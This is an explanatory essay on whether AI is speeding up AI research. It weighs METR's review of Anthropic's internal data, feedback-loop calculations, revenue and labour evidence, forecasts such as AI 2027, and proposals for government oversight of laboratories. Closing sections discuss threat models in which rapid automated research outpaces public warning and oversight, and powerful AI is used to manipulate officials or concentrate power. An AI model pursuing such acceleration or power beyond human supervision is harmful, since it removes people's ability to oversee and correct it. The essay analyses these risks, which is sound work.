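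The October figure comes partly from informal polls on Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the answers very weak evidence because staff gave them little thought and one person's gain isn't the same as the whole company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Respondents may also choose work that AI does well, including some they would never have done by hand.

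Anthropic's records of merged code avoid the problem of self-reporting. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's figure that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that such a large increase is also informative about research. Suppose half of an engineer's time goes on work other than coding, and every line of code needs a fixed amount of that work. Even instant coding could then only double output. For output to rise eightfold, the other work on each line could take no more than an eighth of the total time a line used to take, so engineers must have found ways to do less of it per line.

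Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. One reader replied that making code easier to produce lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Lines of code also vary in value, and engineers may now merge many they once wouldn't have thought worth writing. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that Claude now writes 90 percent of Anthropic's code, but that figure doesn't measure how fast the company's models improve either.

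### Is AI improving faster?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public measure of AI progress, rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. AI assistance can hardly explain that change, because researchers still had no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers any faster when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. So AI progress can accelerate for other reasons.

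The public index shows little further acceleration. In Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the trend since September 2024 is about 14 points a year. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

METR found a different trend when it examined Anthropic's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, between 12 August and 29 October 2026. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for problems with the index as well as statistical error, METR estimated that progress had become about twice as fast, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

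Unreleased models account for part of the difference between the two trends. In its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic had earlier estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, three of which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi considers the acceleration obvious but accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump with Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

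METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in less well-defined work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast. This is a single company's record on its own index, so it can't show whether other laboratories accelerated as much.

Pauses in training make the 2026 trend harder to interpret. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. These delays lower the measured pace, and models that are never released don't count toward the public index.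 When training resumes, catching up could look like acceleration.

### How much of the acceleration did AI cause?

According to Infobae, METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration, though the estimate is very uncertain. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

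The investigators confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster than before. They also had data on staff numbers and algorithmic efficiency, and interviewed about 15 key employees. But compute was still growing, so the finding doesn't show what automated research could do on a fixed stock of chips. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them in their research, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

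Anthropic's redactions keep other researchers from checking most of this reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much", and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment from AI companies but gets free use of their models.

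Anthropic's own statements in September were more cautious. On 1 September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the new model's effect on internal research as "in line with current trends". Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

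That doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's twofold figure, which covers all causes; AI's part of it is about 1.7. The dispute is more about how close to 2 Anthropic already was, and how openly it admitted this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. Its central estimate in the private version was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

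METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL quotes the review's view that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can be sure whether Anthropic is above or below 2, and a rule that depends on that line leaves much to the company's judgement.

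METR's report is still the best evidence that the research loop is working in at least one laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the loop could keep accelerating AI without more staff and chips.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate in September, before METR's report came out. They leave money out of the calculation and multiply three numbers:

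loop strength = r × p × 6.5

- r is the returns to research effort. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year.
- p is the proportional rise in research productivity when AI gains one point on the Epoch index.
- 6.5 is the response of capability to better algorithms. If algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, the index rises by about 0.065 points.

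The last number seems reasonable. At that rate, tripling algorithmic efficiency each year adds about 7 points, and increasing training compute four- to fivefold each year adds another 9 or 10. The total of 16 to 18 points is only a little more than the index has gained each year.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the loop strength is above 1, which requires p to be greater than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent. Algorithms have to improve by about 15 percent to raise the index by one point, and ideas then become harder to find. At r = 1, a laboratory needs about 15 percent more research effort to keep up its pace, so a model that is one point better has to supply at least that much.

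To estimate p, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume AI went from giving researchers no speed-up to giving them a fourfold one over that range. A gain of 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of four. Loop strength is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

Nearly every input is weak. Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold speed-up for Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think staff very probably overestimated the speed-up. Faster human work also raises research output less than proportionally, because research also needs compute. These problems suggest that the true p was below 9 percent over that period. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

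The value of r could be too high or too low, since it depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. The table shows what each would imply if research effort still triples every year and p stays at 9 percent.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns to research (r) | Rise in research productivity needed per index point | Loop strength |
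|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.4 | 42% | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.8 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3-fold | Initial training, used in the calibration | 1.0 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 | 13% | 0.7 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

With the highest estimate, the loop would already sustain itself. Tadepalli's simulation is just as sensitive to the pace of efficiency gains. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

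Even with a loop strength of 0.6, the same equations imply that software progress would eventually become 2.5 times as fast as without AI's help (1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5), if a laboratory's staff and experimental compute kept growing steadily. Growth in training compute would speed up progress further by making the models more capable.

METR's figures fit that result fairly well. Suppose software supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress and compute the other half, and compute has kept its old pace. For total progress to be 1.9 times as fast, software would have to improve 2.8 times as fast. If AI caused 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone would make software improve about 2.4 times as fast. The inputs are rough, so the close match is partly luck. A laboratory with a loop strength above 1 would also pass through this pace on the way to faster ones, and one year's reading isn't enough to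 rule that out.

### Is the loop getting stronger?

Cunningham and colleagues think p is rising, because recent models help researchers far more than early ones did. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which could barely have helped. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions in AI research. Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

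The later staff estimates don't clearly show a further rise in the speed-up per index point. Between April and October, the reported speed-up tripled from about 4 to about 12. If Anthropic's index had been rising by 15 points a year and then rose 1.9 times as fast, it gained about 14 points in those six months. Tripling over 14 points works out to about 8 percent per point, no higher than the earlier 9 percent. On these numbers, researchers were speeding up faster mainly because the models were improving faster. However, the surveys used different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

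In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert accepts that AI has become central to developing AI, but he expects the self-improvement loop to lose strength and progress to be roughly linear. He argues that AI agents are good at improving a single score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. A researcher may gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. Lambert compares the present excitement to the hype during his doctorate about automated machine learning, which never changed how he worked.

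Benchmarks give his argument some support. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people at optimisation problems when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but that models do poorly at complex debugging. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat this year. If he is right, AI may be getting faster at work it could already do, but not taking over the tasks that hold research back. However, a test of what a model can do alone could miss the help it gives a skilled researcher, and METR's staff interviews suggest that this help accounts for most of the speed-up.

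METR's evidence counts against Lambert's view, at least for the past year. The investigators saw no strong diminishing returns, and no shortage of algorithmic ideas, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. They were not confident, because their view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as they got more information. Lambert could also accept that optimisation was fast for a year and still doubt that AI will discover the next major method, since an index of well-defined tasks can't show whether it will.

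### Is the economic loop at work?

AI's effect on national output remains hard to find. Most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect on their firm's productivity or employment. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent and productivity by 1.4 percent over three years. If both forecasts are right, firms would need about 0.6 percent less labour, so much of the gain would come as lower costs rather than higher sales.

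Output figures may miss much of AI's value. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which Brynjolfsson and others asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The estimated benefit to users was substantially larger than AI companies' revenue. But users keep that benefit, so the companies can't spend it on chips. For the economic loop, the money that AI companies can collect or raise matters more than AI's total benefit.

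In software development, a large gain in one task can shrink before it reaches customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it. If Anthropic's eightfold increase in code carried over at the same diminishing rate, it would produce only about 1.7 times as much finished work. Research code differs from consumer software, though, because a laboratory doesn't need customers to download its experiments.

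The calibration for the research loop also gives a rough estimate of the economic loop's strength. If the index keeps gaining 15 points a year, the executives' forecast amounts to about 0.02 percent more output per point. Multiplying this by the response of 6.5, which applies to training compute as well as to algorithms, gives a loop strength of about 0.001, so a loop through national output is negligible at present.

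The loop may be hundreds of times stronger inside the AI companies. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025. That is about 10 percent per index point. If better models caused all the growth and compute purchases kept pace with revenue, the loop strength would be about 0.7. Some of the growth must have come from new customers discovering what older models could already do, so 0.7 is probably too high.

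Even so, Cunningham and colleagues' fuller condition adds this strength to that of the research loop. If the research loop really has a strength of 0.6, the total would pass 1 once better models caused more than about 60 percent of revenue growth. The required share would be lower if the calculation included the compute that revenue buys for experiments and automated researchers.

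## What does each view predict, and how have the predictions fared?

AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, so AI could take over all their work without visibly changing national employment figures. The economic loop couldn't stay hidden, because AI companies would eventually have to sell trillions of dollars' worth of work a year to sustain it. If they sold $5 trillion of work a year at half of what people now charge, they would replace $10 trillion of wages, a sixth of the $60 trillion that Mechanize's founders estimate workers earn worldwide. Some of the AI might do new work, and some displaced workers would find other jobs, but almost everyone would notice the change.

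In an article for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett predict that AI will affect many industries and that its effects will be obvious to most people. They expect waves of job losses to come before explosive growth and to profoundly change public opinion on AI.

People who expect AI research to be automated first make a less specific prediction. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing, because they use new systems internally before releasing them. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) adds that the public might not notice even a dramatic acceleration, because most people already can't keep up with AI.

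| | Broad automation drives acceleration | AI research drives acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs beforehand | Waves of displacement in many industries | Possibly little change outside AI companies |
| Public opinion beforehand | A profound shift | Possibly little change |
| Where faster progress appears first | Sales, chip purchases and output | Unreleased models and companies' internal records |
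| What would count against it | AI progress becomes many times faster while most jobs are unchanged and chip supply grows at its usual pace | AI does nearly all AI research, but AI improves at about its old pace |

Erdil and Barnett's prediction is easier to refute, because they say that job disruption must come first. The research view allows for little job disruption but doesn't require it, so mass unemployment wouldn't refute that view.

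So far, the order of events slightly favours the research view. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, while nine tenths of the executives in a large survey saw no effect of AI on employment or productivity. But a doubling is far short of an explosion, and Anthropic was still adding chips. Erdil and Barnett also allow years or decades for their waves of automation, so a calm labour market in 2026 doesn't contradict their view.

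### Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast for 2045

In April 2025, Patel asked Erdil and Besiroglu on the Dwarkesh Podcast when AI would be able to do everything a remote worker can. Erdil said around 2045, and Besiroglu said four or five years sooner. They thought an intelligence explosion was implausible, but they expected very fast growth. The episode description mentions an economy that doubles every year or two, or growth of 41 to 100 percent a year.

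Besiroglu compared talking about an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power increased enormously, but farming, transport, law and finance changed too, and people moved to cities. He likewise expected smarter AI to be one of many changes.

Erdil and Besiroglu's late date came partly from counting abilities. Over about ten years, the compute used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten factors of ten. AI had gained roughly one major ability for every three factors, first playing complex games, then using language, then reasoning about mathematics and code. Erdil and Besiroglu thought it still needed several more, such as staying on course through a long project and acting independently. They saw room for only three or four more factors of ten before computing took up a sizeable share of world output, enough for about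 one more major ability at the old rate. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, AI companies would use up that room in four to six years, after which progress would slow down.

The weak point is that nobody knows how many separate abilities AI still needs. Wiblin notes in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that AI agents became far more useful in late 2025 without any visible breakthrough in continual learning. More compute and data made each step less likely to fail. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task without error 37 percent of the time, but at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Staying on course through a long task may therefore depend partly on reliability, which companies can improve gradually.

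Besiroglu said two events would change his mind: AI finishing a newly released video game without having seen any guides to it, and OpenAI reaching about $500 billion in revenue. He put the chance of OpenAI reaching $100 billion at about 40 percent but said that wouldn't change his view much, and Erdil pointed out that people spend trillions on oil. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it kept growing by half every quarter, it would pass $500 billion in about a year and a half.

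Erdil expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, and OpenAI advertised an agent that could do roughly that in July of that year. He added that this would matter little, since even travel agents spend most of their time on other things. He also said he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that was even slightly interesting to a mathematician. Wiblin's evidence from 2026 includes an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. That result makes it harder to argue that models only recall what mathematicians already know, though disproving a conjecture is different from inventing a concept.

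Besiroglu's doubts about an intelligence explosion depend partly on when he expects full automation. In the interview, he accepted that if human-level AI arrived by 2027, a software explosion would be quite likely, because AI would have reached that level without a huge increase in compute. By that reasoning, anyone who now expects full automation much earlier than 2045 should also think a software explosion more likely.

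### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes the research loop at its fastest. In the scenario, a fictional company, OpenBrain, focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. The company fully automates coding in early 2027 and has superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans, by the end of that year.

The scenario includes enough numbers for the AI Futures Project to check its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) calculates that reality was moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The project preferred to give each category of prediction equal weight. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75 percent, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule.

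The table compares some of their predictions with events, including events since that grading.

| Prediction | Date in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| AI company valuations of $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025 |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | Late 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
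| Rivals three to nine months behind the leader | Late 2025 | Two months at most |
| $55 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | 2026 | About $68 billion at Anthropic in the third quarter |
| AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast | End of 2026 | About 2.4 times at Anthropic, on a rough calculation from METR's estimates |

In 2025, revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while AI's help with research fell short of it. This fit Erdil and Barnett's expectation that AI would be worth more in ordinary use than in research. By late 2026, AI's help with research appears to have caught up with the scenario, though the 2.4 figure is only a rough estimate for one company.

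At the scenario's pace, AI would complete software tasks that take a person about three working weeks by the end of 2026, with 80 percent reliability. This prediction has become hard to check because, according to Wiblin, the best models have already reached the top of METR's scale.

In August, the AI Futures Project (2026) raised its estimate of actual progress to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The group said its biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI, which did not increase in the survey it had chosen as a measure. It suspects that the survey is a poor measure, because AI seems much more prominent than it was a year earlier. The scenario also predicted that China would bring its AI projects together by mid-2026, which the group doesn't think has happened.

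The wrong prediction about public attention also matters for Erdil and Barnett's forecast, because they expect public opinion to shift. AI companies' sales have grown several times over, apparently without that shift. But Erdil and Barnett expect job losses to cause it, and large-scale job losses haven't happened yet.

### Who has changed their mind?

During 2025, many forecasters came to expect slower progress, but in 2026 they revised their forecasts toward faster progress. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and described them as a "powerful alien tool" two months later. The *AI 2027* team moved its dates back during 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all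 its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again and introduced a simple way to calculate the date. If u is how many times faster AI makes software engineers, and u − 1 doubles at a steady rate, then

months to an automated coder = doubling time × log₂((u needed − 1) ÷ (u now − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimates a speed-up of 2 in August, a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. With these figures, the formula gives a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. If the true speed-up in August was only 1.2, the wait rises to 33 months. If engineers had already reached the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in October, it would be only about four months. METR considers that survey very weak evidence, and the forecast is only as reliable as the estimates used in the formula. The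 formula also predicts only when AI will automate coding, not the rest of AI research.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also revises its author's earlier forecast, raising the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just below 30 percent. It predicts much better short-term performance on big software projects whose results are easy and cheap to check.

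Barnett has kept his position. After Anthropic reported that Claude was writing most of the company's code, he replied that "data and compute bottlenecks" stood in the way of AI that improves itself, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026). He had made the compute argument in 2025, and data had become central to Mechanize's essays and business. Anthropic's own forecast was less dramatic than the reaction to it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that AI can't yet design its own successor and that reaching that point isn't inevitable. It thinks AI will most likely keep speeding up engineering while people stay in charge of research.

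Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) answers two objections about data. The first is that AI needs millions of examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Forethought replies that automated researchers could invent a learning method that needs far fewer examples, and that this method would very likely work outside the data centre too. The second objection is that past progress depended on ever more training data. Forethought replies that better software means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, so a software explosion doesn't rely on data growing faster.

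The reply about software is weaker if Beren Millidge is right that most past gains came from better data. Forethought concedes in the full title of its article that data bottlenecks would still slow an explosion. Barnett's objection is therefore a stronger argument against the fastest forecasts than against any acceleration at all.

Lifland now gives some weight to both sides' arguments. He thinks adding data to the AI Futures Project's model would probably make its dates slightly later. But he expects the later stages to go faster than in the model, because AI would by then be automating chip research, chip production and much of the wider economy. Erdil and Barnett (2025), in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, discussed how widely forecast dates varied even within Epoch AI's team.

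### Has AI begun to take people's jobs?

The clearest sign of disruption is among young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) updates a Stanford study of jobs with many tasks that AI can do. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

Erdil and Barnett could see this as an early sign of the first wave, since it affects ordinary jobs outside AI research. But a gap among the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs is much smaller than the disruption they describe.

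AI may not have caused the whole gap either. People can do many of the exposed jobs from home, and beginners are harder to train when their colleagues are rarely in the office. Firms with many remote staff might therefore hire fewer beginners even if AI had made no difference. If young people are also losing ground in remote jobs that AI does badly, remote work is probably part of the cause. Recent graduates' difficulties may not be due to AI either, because firms that expect a downturn often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

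If firms respond to AI mainly by not hiring, the disruption could also be less visible than Erdil and Barnett expect. A company that leaves ten junior posts unfilled attracts much less attention than one that lays off ten people. The public might take years to connect a shortage of entry-level jobs with AI, which would delay the change in opinion.

AI models still struggle with complicated real-world work, according to Wiblin, who describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers the gap between AI's performance on tidy and messy tasks one of the biggest open questions in forecasting. If the gap lasts, neither side should expect widespread job losses soon, but AI could still speed up the parts of research that computers can check.

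### How much warning would society get?

In Erdil and Barnett's view, society would get years of warning, perhaps decades. People would see AI take over one kind of work after another, and voters would demand a response well before growth became explosive. They therefore think policymakers are wrong to assume that the public will keep caring as little about AI as it does now. They also advise people to prepare for AI to take over jobs gradually, not all at once.

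Chan and colleagues think governments have to prepare for an intelligence explosion before they see clear signs of one, because it would move faster than normal policymaking. They are particularly concerned about threats that AI can speed up more than the defences against them. For example, AI might help design both a virus and a vaccine in days, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient.

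Erdil and Barnett reply that research alone can't take AI that far. A laboratory would soon need more chips, and outsiders can see data centres and power stations being built. This construction would warn them of a long acceleration but not a short one. If software improved eight times as fast for six months before the chip shortage took hold, the laboratory would make four years' worth of software progress, and its AI could acquire dangerous abilities before any new data centre opened.

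A slower research loop would give society more time, which Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* suggests could be good. If AI companies had to learn each kind of work from the people who do it, the public would see much more of what AI could do as it developed.

### Should governments watch laboratories or the labour market?

Erdil and Barnett expect most of AI's revenue to come from ordinary office work, so they think tracking how well AI does that work will probably be more important than tracking how well it does research.

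Chan and colleagues want governments to look inside the laboratories. They note that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover how companies use AI in their own research or don't specify what companies must measure. They propose that leading companies report:

- how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers
- how much of the research AI contributes, and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient
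- who decides to give AI systems a larger role, how people supervise them, and what has gone wrong.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider placing independent auditors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at power plants. To limit the burden, the strictest rules would apply only to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research or pass some threshold of ability. They acknowledge that these powers carry risks, such as that a government could abuse controls on research to slow every company except the one it favoured.

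Employment statistics would miss an acceleration among a few thousand researchers, and laboratory reports would reveal little about job losses among clerks and call centre staff, so monitoring only one would leave a gap. Chan and colleagues' proposals include emergency plans for labour market shocks, so their approach doesn't depend on the research loop coming first.

### Would power gather in a few companies?

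Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion would weaken the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on each other. A country with a modest military lead might turn it into a decisive one, and a rival that expected this might attack first. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade or manipulate key officials. In the longer run, a leader who had automated the work of the state would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

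Power could gather in a few companies on either view. Broad automation wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the thousands of firms using AI might not control it. A few very large companies already pay for most of the data centres, and the economic loop would require them, or others like them, to spend far more. But customers, regulators and competitors would have more time to respond if it happened gradually.

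Today's best laboratory has only a small lead, which offers some protection because its rivals would soon have similar systems. *AI 2027* assumed a lead of three to nine months, since revised to two months at most. But if an explosion made progress ten times as fast, a two-month lead would equal 20 months of progress at today's pace.
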